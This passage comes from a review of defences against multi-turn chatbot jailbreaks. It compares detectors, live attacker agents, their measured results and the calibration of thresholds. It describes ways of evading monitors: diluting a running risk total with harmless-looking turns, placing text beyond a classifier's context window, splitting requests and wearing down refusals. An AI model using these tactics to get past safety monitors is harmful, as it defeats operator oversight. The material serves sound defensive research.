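4. If G is below A but above a set fraction of it, the system runs a second check.

In this invented example, the harmless average corresponds to a score of 0.15, the alarm level is 3 and the uncertain band starts at 1.5:

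| Turn | r | Added to the total | G | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.46 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | None |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1.24 | None |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2.12 | Second check |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 3.24 | Alarm |

The alarm sounds even though no turn scores above 0.35. A single turn at 0.80 would add 3.12 and trigger the alarm immediately, so the method also works as an override for high scores.

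The return to zero prevents a long harmless opening from hiding a later attack. The total equals the largest sum over all possible starting points, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains for a different application. In the example, that sum starts at turn 2. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same method within a single prompt to detect a lasting rise in a model's uncertainty about the next word fragment while ignoring brief spikes.

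An attacker can still lower the total by adding low-scoring messages. Each message scored 0.10 subtracts 0.46, so two of them cancel one message scored 0.30. SafeDream's scores may partly counter this because they come from the model's state after the whole conversation so far, so earlier messages can keep later scores high.

The second check estimates how vulnerable the conversation is. A small network predicts the model's internal state over the next three turns, in eight simulated continuations with messages taken from attacks and eight with harmless messages. SafeDream continues the running total in all sixteen. If the average final total is much higher in the attack continuations than in the harmless ones, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

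### Results for SafeDream

On three sets of multi-turn attacks, *SafeDream* reports recall of 88.7% to 91.8% and false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. On one of these sets, SafeMTData, SafeDream caught 89.7% of the attacks and the phrase-based formula caught none. This suggests that for gradual attacks, how each turn is scored matters more than how the scores are added up.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed on the largest set, XGuard-Train. The warning time is the average number of turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful reply.

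| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without the running total | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without the second check | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |
| Second check using only attack continuations | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 turns |

The CUSUM running total reduced false alarms, but it caught fewer attacks and caught them later. This is surprising, since the usual reason to add up scores is to catch attacks whose individual turns look harmless. Raising the threshold of the version without a running total would also have reduced false alarms. The researchers did not compare the two versions at the same false positive rate, so it is unclear whether the running total itself helped.

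The second check seems more valuable. Removing it cut recall by 13 percentage points and halved the warning time. But the false positive rate also rose. Removing the check can't have caused that by itself, because the check can only add alarms. The check's simulated conversations also help train the risk score, so the version without the check probably had a worse risk score.

The warning time depends on what counts as a harmful reply. Three classifiers judged each reply, and the main results count a reply as harmful if at least two of them called it harmful. Under that definition, the average alarm comes 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply, but if one classifier is enough, it comes 1.53 turns after. The comparison with other guard models is also uneven. WildGuard's average alarm came 0.53 turns after the first harmful reply, but the researchers had set it to judge the chatbot's replies,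 so it could hardly warn before a harmful reply existed.

The harmless conversations were probably easier to classify than real ones. GPT-4o wrote them on the same topics as the attacks and with similar numbers of turns, and the researchers replaced any conversation in which one of the three classifiers flagged a turn. This removed the borderline cases most likely to cause false alarms. The process may also have left differences in writing style that helped the detector. Even so, the false positive rate was several times the rate the phrase-based formula had on real chats.

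There is some evidence that the detector uses the course of the conversation and not only its style. Shuffling the turns lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.908 to 0.633. All the tests used one chatbot model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method also requires the operator to be able to read the model's internal activity.

### Three signals of where a conversation is heading

Mishra and colleagues developed the Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, which measures changes that a score for one message would miss. The weighted sum mentioned earlier combines three signals:

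- **Drift** compares the meaning of the user's opening aim with a summary of the conversation so far. It is low while the conversation stays on the same subject.
- **Information accumulation** records what the chatbot has revealed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive facts have more weight, and the signal rises faster as a profile nears completion.
- **Compliance gradient** fits a straight line to the chatbot's refusals over the last six turns or so. It rises when refusals become less frequent.

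Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,200 generated conversations with eight user turns each. Half were attacks, and the rest were harmless counterparts on similar topics. The attacks split a harmful request into pieces, wore down the model's refusals or collected facts about a target. The researchers used 720 conversations for training, 240 for choosing thresholds and 240 for testing.

The overall ROC-AUC was about 0.60, but results varied widely by attack type. The weighted sum scored 0.985 on divided requests and 1.000 on attacks that wore down refusals, but only 0.159 on attacks that collected facts. It usually scored these fact-collecting attacks below their harmless counterparts because the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, while the attacks used fictional people. The harmless conversations therefore contained more recognisable names, which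 raised their accumulation signal.

The sum did even worse on attacks written by people, with a ROC-AUC of 0.063 on a set of 750 such attacks and 222 real harmless chats, all with three user turns. In an earlier comparison with a similar result, Mishra and colleagues traced the problem to drift, because ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do. A threshold on this score would mainly flag people who ask wide-ranging questions.

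The researchers therefore trained a small network, CRA-Net, on the three signals and five other features of each turn, such as the length of the reply. It scored 0.993 on the original test but 0.829 after GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates behind the conversations, because much of its original score came from recognising the wording. A second version, trained to ignore differences between attack types, scored 0.919 on both tests. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged 17.5% of the reworded harmless conversations.

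The learned versions usually ranked human-written attacks above benign conversations, with ROC-AUCs of 0.919 and 0.929, but their thresholds did not transfer. At the threshold set on generated conversations, the first version caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

Mishra and colleagues then expanded the benchmark to 2,000 conversations and five types of attack, and set the threshold using 1,000 ordinary chats. At a threshold of 0.476, the second version flagged every one of these chats, and at 0.492 it flagged none. Because the gap is so narrow, a small change in traffic could greatly change how many ordinary chats are flagged. The paper also reports 90% recall at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, but raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. The 90% may be the target used to set the threshold rather than a measured result.

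The second version was also weak at detecting new types of attack. When the researchers trained it on four types and tested it on the fifth, its ROC-AUC averaged 0.647. The score was 1.000 for attacks that wore down refusals but 0.259, well below chance, for divided requests.

Existing models that read the full conversation did better. GPT-4o-mini separated the attacks from the harmless conversations perfectly on both the original and the reworded tests. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the human-written attacks. CRA-Net takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its three signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn. In the same timing test, Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read the entire conversation, so the framework's speed advantage is small.

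### One learned score for the conversation

Hu and colleagues built a classifier in which one network summarises each message, and a second compares the summaries and returns one probability for the whole conversation. It has no separate rule for adding up turns. They trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. The operator sets a single threshold, which was 0.5 in the tests.

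When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with an average of the message summaries, followed by a linear classifier, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. This simpler version is equivalent to averaging a log-odds score for each turn, so the limit on averages applies. It still caught three-quarters of the attacks because training had adjusted its turn scores to suit an average, which isn't possible with a fixed formula.

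The same test set provides a rare comparison of override and joint rules on complete conversations. Hu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, to judge each conversation in three ways: whether the user's aim was manipulative, how much harm could result, and whether the conversation contained known jailbreak tactics. They then combined the three yes-or-no answers:

| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
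|---|---|---|
| At least one yes | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| At least two yes | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Learned conversation score | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The override rule caught 10 more of every 100 attacks than the rule that required two answers, but it also flagged 2.6 more of every 100 harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the override rule would raise about 260 more false alarms for each additional attack it caught. Both rules missed more than half of the attacks, so the main weakness was in the answers, not in how the rules combined them.

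The learned classifier had an advantage over the general-purpose models because its training data contained the same broad kinds of attack as the test. Hu and colleagues removed conversations that overlapped with the training set, but 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks were generated, and generated attacks can share a style even when their words differ. The result is strong evidence that training on conversations helps with familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it helps with new ones.

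The classifier also keeps only the latest 24 turns, counting both the user's and the chatbot's, and only the first 256 tokens of each turn. An attacker could put important text outside these limits.

### Accuracy, delay and ease of inspection

The table uses SafeDream's results on XGuard-Train and those of the second version of CRA-Net on the reworded conversations. The last column assumes that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack.

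| Method | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak plus accumulation | 90.8% | 1.2% | 13 |
| SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 89 |
| CRA-Net | About 90% | 17.5% | 194 |
| Hierarchical transformer | 92.1% | 2.8% | 30 |

Each method was tested on a different set of conversations, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Peak plus accumulation has the fewest false alarms in the table, but the attacks in its test consisted of phrases it was built to find. The hierarchical transformer was tested on the widest range of attacks, and its harmless examples included both real chats and generated conversations that resembled attacks.

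Conversation length can also distort such tests. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to distinguish successful from failed Crescendo attacks by how the meaning of the messages changed. Their ROC-AUC was 0.99 at first, largely because failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. When they used only the first six turns of conversations that had at least six, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Mishra and colleagues found the same problem in an older dataset, where every gradual attack had three user turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns separated the two groups perfectly. Their own benchmark avoids this by giving every conversation eight user turns.

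Only two of the four papers measured how early a detector reacts, and they used different measures. SafeDream's alarm came 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply, under its main definition. CRA-Net's second version crossed its threshold with an average of 3.65 turns left in eight-turn attacks that kept their original wording. Hu and colleagues tested only complete conversations, so their classifier might need the last few turns to reach its reported accuracy.

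Ozmen and Majumdar's results suggest that early detection is difficult. Their method predicted which attacks would succeed with a ROC-AUC of 0.61 when given only the first two turns, compared with 0.70 when given all six. Llama Guard 4, a harm classifier from Meta, scored 0.57 with six turns and 0.49 with four. Every conversation in the test was an attack, so these figures don't measure how well either method separates attacks from harmless conversations.

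Peak plus accumulation is the easiest method to inspect. An operator can see which phrases matched, recalculate the score by hand and remove a phrase that causes false alarms. SafeDream's running total shows when the risk rose, but one network computes each increase from another network's internal activity. The signals from Mishra and colleagues have clear names, and the framework can report how much each contributed to a flag. That explanation can still mislead, for example by attributing a flag to drift when a harmless user has only changed the subject.

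The hierarchical transformer's scores are the hardest to explain. In 1,000 conversations, Hu and colleagues found that the model's attention was more concentrated on later user messages in attacks than in harmless chats. This can direct a reviewer to part of a conversation, but it doesn't explain why the score was high. If the classifier wrongly flags a novelist, the operator can raise the threshold for everyone or retrain the model, but has no separate condition to adjust.

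## Tests against live attackers: graded responses during a conversation

Recall on stored attacks may be a poor guide to how many live attacks a system would stop, because the messages in a stored transcript stay the same whatever the defence does. A live attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, so a refusal can prompt a new approach and a partial answer can reveal which approach is working. A cautious reply also gives the attacker less to build on.

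The live attackers in these tests are language models. One of the strongest is X-Teaming, a group of cooperating agents that plan an attack, rewrite messages that fail, and check whether the replies are getting closer to the goal.

### What adapting adds to an attack

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, ran stored and live attacks on the same tasks. They took 466 medical questions that a patient might ask a chatbot, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound, and followed each with three more messages pressing for an unsafe answer. In the fixed version, a model wrote the follow-ups in advance, using urgency, then a claim of authority, then emotional pressure. In the second version, the attacker kept that order but reworded each message after reading the reply. The live attacker could choose any tactic. These are the percentages of replies from GPT-4.1-mini that an automated judge rated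 unsafe:

| Attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 34.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Fixed tactics, new wording | 34.3 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
| Live | 34.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |

By turn 4, rewording had made almost no difference, while letting the attacker choose tactics freely had added 19 percentage points. Sheoran and Hao conclude that choosing the right tactic matters far more than polishing its wording. But most of the gap was already there by turn 2, when about half of the live attacker's messages only restated the request. The fixed tactics may have been weak, in which case the gap overstates the value of adapting.

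The same live attacker did badly against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of unsafe replies fell from 31.8% at turn 1 to 4.1% at turn 4, while the share of replies that openly named the manipulation rose from 0.9% to 38.8%. Persistence can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed if the model or its safeguards treat earlier pressure as evidence of an attack.

### How THRD scores a turn

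THRD, a defence from June 2026, carries that evidence forward with an explicit rule. It needs no training, because it prompts a language model for three judgements at each turn:

- the risk of the current message, R, from 1 to 5
- whether the user's intent has escalated over the conversation, J_h
- whether the chatbot's last response helped the attack along, J_r

It combines the second and third judgements with a weighted root of squares and multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks as R rises:

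context = [1 − (R − 1) / 4] × √(α·J_h² + β·J_r²)

The factor is 1 when R is 1, 0.5 when R is 3, and 0 when R is 5, so context counts most when the current message looks innocent. If the two judgements are each weighted 0.5, the square root lies between their average and the higher of the two, so one high judgement has more influence than it would in an average.

THRD also adds a penalty when risk is rising from turn to turn. The chatbot answers normally if the final score is below 2.0, gives a constrained answer between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses above that. A score in the middle range changes the answer without triggering a second check.

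The following example uses THRD's shrinking factor, square root and thresholds. It simply adds the parts together, and the judgements, the weights (0.5 each) and the size of the penalty are invented. Suppose a message has an R of 2, with J_h at 2 and J_r at 1:

1. The square root is √(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 1.58.
2. The factor is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, so the context adds 1.19.
3. The score is now 2 + 1.19 = 3.19, which calls for a constrained answer.
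4. A penalty of 0.40 for rising risk brings it to 3.59, and the chatbot refuses.

As the first message of a conversation, the same text would score 2.0 and get a constrained answer.

The exact formula seems to matter little. The researchers tested seven versions against Tempest, an attack that searches a tree of possible conversations, with 100 harmful instructions. The attack success rate stayed below 2% on both chatbot models in every version. Replacing the square root with a weighted sum lowered the rate from 0.57% to 0.25% on Qwen2.5-7B and raised it from 0.85% to 1.53% on Llama 3 8B.

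### Results against X-Teaming

On Qwen2.5-7B, THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench tasks from 100% to 4.0%. Refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 24 (9.6%) to 31 (12.4%). Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by at most 1.5%.

The researchers then removed parts of the system on Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
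| Current message only | 33.3% |
| Without the history judgement | 26.1% |
| Without the current-message score | 25.4% |
| Without the response judgement | 17.1% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Complete system | 1.6% |

Dropping any one of the three judgements raised attack success far more than changing the formula did. The history and response judgements partly overlap, since removing both raised attack success by 32 percentage points, less than the 40-point sum of their separate effects. Some of the increase may also come from the thresholds, because removing a judgement that adds to the score leaves fewer conversations above 3.5. A lower threshold might have made the increase smaller.

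THRD first refused at turn 1 in 18.0% of attacks on Qwen and 29.1% on Llama, and at turn 2 in more than half of the attacks on each model. On Qwen, 26.2% of attacks reached turn 3 without a refusal, compared with 9.1% on Llama. These attacks escalate quickly, so the results are weak evidence of how THRD would handle attacks that unfold over twenty or thirty turns.

Setting the lower threshold at 2.0 mainly affects harmless users. At 1.0, the lowest possible message score, THRD would flag almost every harmless prompt, and at 2.0 it flags fewer than 20%. The opening messages of attacks mostly scored between 2 and 4, so many of them would have received constrained answers before there was any conversation history to judge. Harmless users whose prompts are flagged may also get vaguer answers than they needed, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

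THRD takes about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on one high-end consumer graphics card. The history judgement accounts for 63% of that time with Qwen and 78% with Llama. Attackers can adapt to a known rule, and X-Teaming was not designed to evade THRD.

### Checking only the latest exchange

The "current message only" row best isolates the effect of applying a single-turn defence at every turn, because the judge and the attacker stay the same. The defence stopped more than half of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, but a third of all attempts still succeeded.

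The researchers also compared THRD with two published single-turn defences, SAGE and PROACT. All three cut the success rate of AutoDAN, a single-message attack, to zero. SAGE took only about 5 to 8 seconds per turn but failed badly against X-Teaming. The comparison leaves out other defences designed for conversations. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes one that uses a trained monitor to warn the chatbot about hidden intent. The monitor cut attack success by 51.2%. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* describes another, which borrows methods from control theory to keep the conversation within safe limits. The results therefore support using conversation history more strongly than they support choosing THRD over other methods that use it.

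An earlier survey tested existing guard models against both stored and live multi-turn attacks. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, put several guardrails around Llama 3 8B and measured these attack success rates:

| Guardrail | ActorAttack (stored) | X-Teaming (live) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | 10.7% | 95% |
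| GradientCuff | 11.8% | 64% |

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, stopped about half of the stored attacks that would have succeeded, but it did not lower the success rate of live attacks. Live attacks succeeded slightly more often with a guard than without one, probably by chance, since the live test had only 100 tasks. The stored and live attacks also differ in strength, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference in results comes from the live attacker adapting.

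The versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that Wang and colleagues call "session-level" in this test judged the prompt together with the chatbot's reply, not the whole conversation. Their conclusion that session-level guardrails are weak against advanced multi-turn attacks therefore applies to guards that check one exchange at a time. The test doesn't show that a guard with access to the full history would fail. THRD, which uses the history, held the same attack to a 1.6% success rate on the same chatbot model, though with different tasks.

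### One refusal or a closed conversation?

Once THRD refuses a high-risk message, it refuses every later message in that conversation. The rule is meant to stop attackers who try again. Without it, attack success on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, so some attackers did succeed after a refusal. The rule reduced attack success much less than any one of the three judgements did.

The argument against closing a conversation is that a single mistake blocks a harmless user from continuing it. XSTest can't measure this harm because each of its prompts stands alone, with no earlier messages to misread or later ones to refuse. THRD's 12.4% refusal rate therefore doesn't show how often it would close a long, harmless conversation.

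An invented case shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, catches 90% of harmful requests, and makes independent errors. A harmless conversation lasts 20 turns, and an attacker is willing to try ten times:

| Response to a flag | Harmless conversations closed | Harmless turns refused | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse that turn only | 0% | 1% | 65% |
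| Close after the second flag | 1.7% | 1.5% | 19% |
| Close after the first flag | 18% | 10% | 10% |

Closing the conversation at the first flag refuses ten times as many harmless turns as refusing only the flagged message. Waiting for a second flag before closing it avoids most of the additional refusals and keeps most of the protection. However, a novelist whose story triggers one flag will probably trigger another, so the second-flag rule is harsher on such users than the table suggests.

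Permanent refusal is easier to defend for a chatbot that handles dangerous material and has few ordinary users. Justifying it for a general chatbot requires a false alarm rate measured over whole conversations, the kind of rate that *Conf-Guard* controls. *THRD* acknowledges that the rule may be too conservative for general use and suggests a reversible version. The chatbot could also move from refusal to constrained answers, then return to normal service after several low-scoring turns, but *THRD* does not test this.

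### Waiting for the reply that completes the harm

TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built to check each reply before the user receives it, has one trained model in place of THRD's separate judgements and formula. At every turn it outputs "pass" or "block", and the turn at which it should block is:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(x_t, g) = 1

Here x_t is the conversation up to and including the draft reply, g is the harmful goal, and Suff is 1 if x_t contains enough information to achieve g. If Suff is never 1, t* is infinite and the monitor should let every turn pass. TurnGate doesn't receive g as input when it makes a decision. The researchers used g only to label the training data.

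The researchers trained TurnGate on their Multi-Turn Intent Dataset of 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. In half of them, an automated attacker pursued 400 harmful goals, with 20 conversations per goal. Whenever it got stuck, it went back to an earlier point and tried another route. A language model identified the turn at which the attacker achieved its goal. A second model checked that turn and confirmed that the conversation up to the previous turn had not been enough to achieve the goal. The other 8,000 conversations have harmless goals but use similar vocabulary.

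A small model, Qwen3-4B, first learned to copy these labels. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing safe turns and blocking at t*, and penalised misses, false alarms and early blocks. The project page, *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the main score for timing. If t* is turn 4, a block at turn 4 earns 1 point, a block at turn 2 earns 0.5, and a block after turn 4 earns nothing.

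These are the results on stored conversations:

| Monitor | Blocked at t* | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with replies | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
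| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of attacks, counting early blocks because they also prevent the harm. Its earlier version stopped 62% and GPT-5.2 stopped 21%. The comparison is fair because all three had false positive rates of 16% to 17%. Part of GPT-5.2's deficit comes from having no training on this dataset. The percentages are also less certain than the number of conversations suggests, because the test conversations come from only about 60 harmful and 60 harmless goals.

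A false positive rate of 16.6% is high, though the harmless conversations were chosen to resemble attacks. In one, a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking over three turns. TurnGate let all three pass, while Qwen3Guard and both GPT-5.2 monitors each blocked at a different turn. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack and the same error rates held, TurnGate would produce about 200 false alarms for each attack it stopped.

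The results don't isolate the benefit of reading the draft reply, because all the trained versions read it and the two GPT-5.2 monitors had different instructions as well as different inputs. The survey by Wang and colleagues makes a closer comparison, testing three guard models on the prompt alone and on the prompt with its reply. All three wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts with the reply included. On stored multi-turn attacks, adding the reply lowered attack success from 14.3% to 10.7% with GuardReasoner and hardly changed it with the other two.

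### TurnGate against a live attacker

Shen and colleagues also ran the automated attacker directly against TurnGate. The attacker had succeeded on 26% of the goals after one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% after five rounds. Against the next-best monitor, which infers the user's intention from the conversation, it had succeeded on about 77% after five rounds. If each round had an independent 26% chance of success on every goal, the attacker would have succeeded against TurnGate on 78% of the goals after five rounds. The actual result of 68% suggests that some goals were consistently harder to achieve than others.

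In TurnGate, which Shen and colleagues describe as a proof of concept, a block also ends the conversation, but the attacker could return to an earlier point and continue the attack from there. This weakens the case for permanent refusal, which protects only the conversation in which the flag occurs.

TurnGate had an advantage in this test because the same kind of attacker had produced its training data. Against a different attacker, which uses several cooperating agents, it still reduced attack success, but by less. With harmful requests from three other benchmarks, attack success fell in 10 of 12 categories, all except economic harm and malware.

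The classifier also performed worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version, and blocked 26.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 2.6%.

The versions trained and tested on one subject also made fewer errors. On average, they missed 16.3% of attacks and blocked 4.9% of harmless conversations, while the joint version missed 17.7% and blocked 16.6%. It is unclear why training on both subjects produced so many more false alarms. An operator might do better with a separate monitor for each subject, but would have to maintain several and decide which one applies.

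As tested, TurnGate has no adjustable threshold because it picks whichever decision has the higher probability under the model. An operator could use the model's probability for "block" as a conversation-level score and set two thresholds on it. The chatbot could then give a more general answer when the score falls between the thresholds and refuse only when it exceeds the higher one. Shen and colleagues mention safe alternatives and clarifying questions as possible extensions.

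### Warning the chatbot instead of blocking

Sheoran and Hao tested a milder response on their medical conversations. A classifier, also based on GPT-4.1-mini, labeled each message as benign or as one of five kinds of medical risk. If it detected a risk, the system added a note to the message with the name of the risk and instructions for how the chatbot should behave, then let the chatbot answer. Under live attack, these notes cut the share of unsafe replies at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%. They helped less at turn 2, where 46.1% of replies were still unsafe.

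The classifier's accuracy at naming the risk fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4, mostly because it confused one kind of harm with another. But it labelled only 1.5% of the turn-4 messages benign. If a rule has a separate threshold for each harm category, pressure can move a conversation into the wrong category, and the rule then applies the wrong threshold. A rule that uses the highest score in any category would be less affected.

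The classifier wrongly flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, and a version based on Claude Sonnet flagged 16. A false alarm does less harm here than under THRD, since the user still gets an answer and the conversation continues. However, Sheoran and Hao did not measure how the notes changed answers to harmless questions, and the XSTest prompts were single messages without earlier conversation.

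The classifier flagged nearly every message in the attacks, and the chatbot had no standing safety instructions. Much of the improvement might therefore have come from giving the chatbot any warning at all. Comparing the notes with one permanent instruction would show whether the classifier was needed, and running both on long, harmless medical conversations would show which disrupts them less often.

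## Studies of how thresholds are set and whether they hold

An operator has to choose a value for every threshold in a rule, and each added threshold multiplies the number of combinations. Five thresholds with 20 candidate values each give 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. A computer can try them all on saved scores without running the classifiers again. It is much harder to tell whether the combination that performs best on those scores will do as well on new traffic.

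### How much data the thresholds need

Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that a rule's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 2,995. The operator therefore needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. To have a 90% chance of passing this test, a rule's true rate must be no higher than about one false alarm in 28,000 cases. If the operator tests 10,000 cases instead, the rule can raise up to four false alarms and still meet the 95% standard.

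The cases must also be independent and counted in the same unit as the limit. A sample of 3,000 messages from 100 users provides less evidence than one from 3,000 users, and a limit on false alarms per conversation requires 3,000 conversations.

These figures apply to a single rule chosen in advance. A rule with an actual false positive rate of 0.2% has a 0.25% chance of flagging none of 3,000 benign prompts, so among 1,000 unrelated rules of this quality, two or three would pass by luck. Neighbouring settings flag mostly the same prompts, so the problem is smaller than it would be with 3.2 million unrelated settings, but the best-scoring rule from a large search will still tend to look better than it is.

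One remedy is to choose the setting on one set of data and check it on 3,000 fresh cases. This works only once, because if the setting fails and the operator picks another, the fresh cases have become tuning data. The alternative is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion equally among all the settings. With 3.2 million settings, this raises the number of error-free cases required from 3,000 to about 18,000.

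Checking each part of a rule separately takes more data than checking the whole rule. Five override conditions with false positive rates of 0.02% each have a combined rate of at most 0.1%, but confirming even one of those individual rates takes about 15,000 benign prompts with no false positives. Attack examples are even scarcer. If an operator has 20 examples of a rare attack type and the rule catches all of them, the 95% lower confidence limit on its recall is only 86%.

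### Choosing two thresholds together

A search for thresholds can take less work if it tests the settings in a sensible order. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for a system that sorts documents by a question unrelated to safety, such as whether a review complains about waiting times. A small model first reads an extract. If its confidence is below one threshold, it reads the full document, and if its confidence is then below a second threshold, a large model decides. The researchers want the cheapest pair of thresholds for which the system's answers agree with the large model's often enough.

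Their grid has up to 32 values for the first threshold and 64 for the second, or 2,048 pairs. The search works as follows:

1. Fix a value for the first threshold.
2. Start with the strictest second threshold, which sends the most documents to the large model, and test whether the error rate is acceptable.
3. Move to more lenient values until one fails the test, then stop.
4. Repeat for every value of the first threshold, and choose the cheapest pair that passed.

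If no pair passes, the large model processes every input. Testing the pairs in a fixed order reduces the number of cases needed. Within one sequence, the search can approve a bad pair only if it wrongly passes the first bad pair it reaches, so each sequence has one opportunity for error instead of 64. The researchers therefore divide the 5% risk among 32 sequences rather than 2,048 pairs. In the earlier example of a 0.1% limit, this would lower the number of error-free cases required from about 10,600 to 6,500.

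The same procedure would work for a joint condition on intent and harm. For each intent threshold, an operator would lower the harm threshold step by step, which can only add false alarms, and stop when the false positive rate fails the test. The operator would then choose the passing pair that catches the most attacks. The benefit shrinks with more thresholds. With five thresholds of 20 values each, there would be 160,000 sequences, and the number of cases required would fall only from 18,000 to 15,000.

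The guarantee in *CascadeFilter* also applies only to the fixed collection of documents that the calibration sample was randomly drawn from. Chat traffic keeps changing, so an operator would have to repeat the calibration.

### Conformal calibration of missed attacks

*Conf-Guard*, from November 2026, sets each threshold separately to meet a target for missed attacks, which avoids a search over combinations. The method, conformal calibration, needs a set of attack conversations with the first harmful reply marked in each. The guard checks every reply before the user sees it and computes a risk score. For each conversation, the highest score up to and including the first harmful reply is the highest threshold that would have stopped the attack in time. The operator then picks the highest threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ conversations, rounded up, where n is the number of conversations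 in the set and γ is the target share of attacks stopped.

With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop 55 of them, because 61 × 0.9 is 54.9, which rounds up to 55. If a new attack is the same kind as the other 60, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking. The threshold stops it in at least 55 of those places, which is 90.2% of the time. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the classifier is.

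The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new attack could just as well have been one of the calibration attacks. The assumption applies to whole conversations, so an attacker may change tactics between turns without violating it. *Conf-Guard* gives the example of a developer who hires red teams at random from a pool and then faces another attacker from the same pool. Real attackers who have studied the guard, or who use a technique invented after the calibration, don't fit this description. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time.

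The method guarantees a limit on missed attacks but not on false refusals. A guard that ended every conversation immediately would meet any target for missed attacks, so the method is useful only if the scores separate attacks from harmless conversations well.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If no two scores are tied, one in 20 calibration sets of 15 conversations would give a threshold that stops a true share of attacks below about 82%. For sets of 416 conversations, that figure is about 88%.

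### Stopping when any detector fires, or when all do

The researchers combined two scores. The first is the probability of a jailbreak from an existing classifier, such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. The second measures how far a message is from harmless text. A separate model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance to the five nearest messages in a harmless reference set. This score can be high for an unusual but innocent message, and it doesn't identify the kind of harm involved.

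Each score can have its own calibrated threshold, and *Conf-Guard* gives two ways to join them:

- **Stop when any detector fires.** Every detector keeps the threshold for the overall target. One detector already stops 90% of attacks by itself, and adding another can only stop more.
- **Stop only when all detectors have fired.** An attack now gets through if even one detector misses it, so the misses can add up. With m detectors, each must meet a stricter target of 1 − (1 − γ)/m. For two detectors and an overall target of 90%, that is 95% each.

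The second rule is a joint condition that the detectors can meet in different turns. Its stricter targets require lower thresholds, which cancel some of the reduction in false alarms that a joint condition normally brings. The paper also describes a less strict correction that uses the detectors' tendency to agree.

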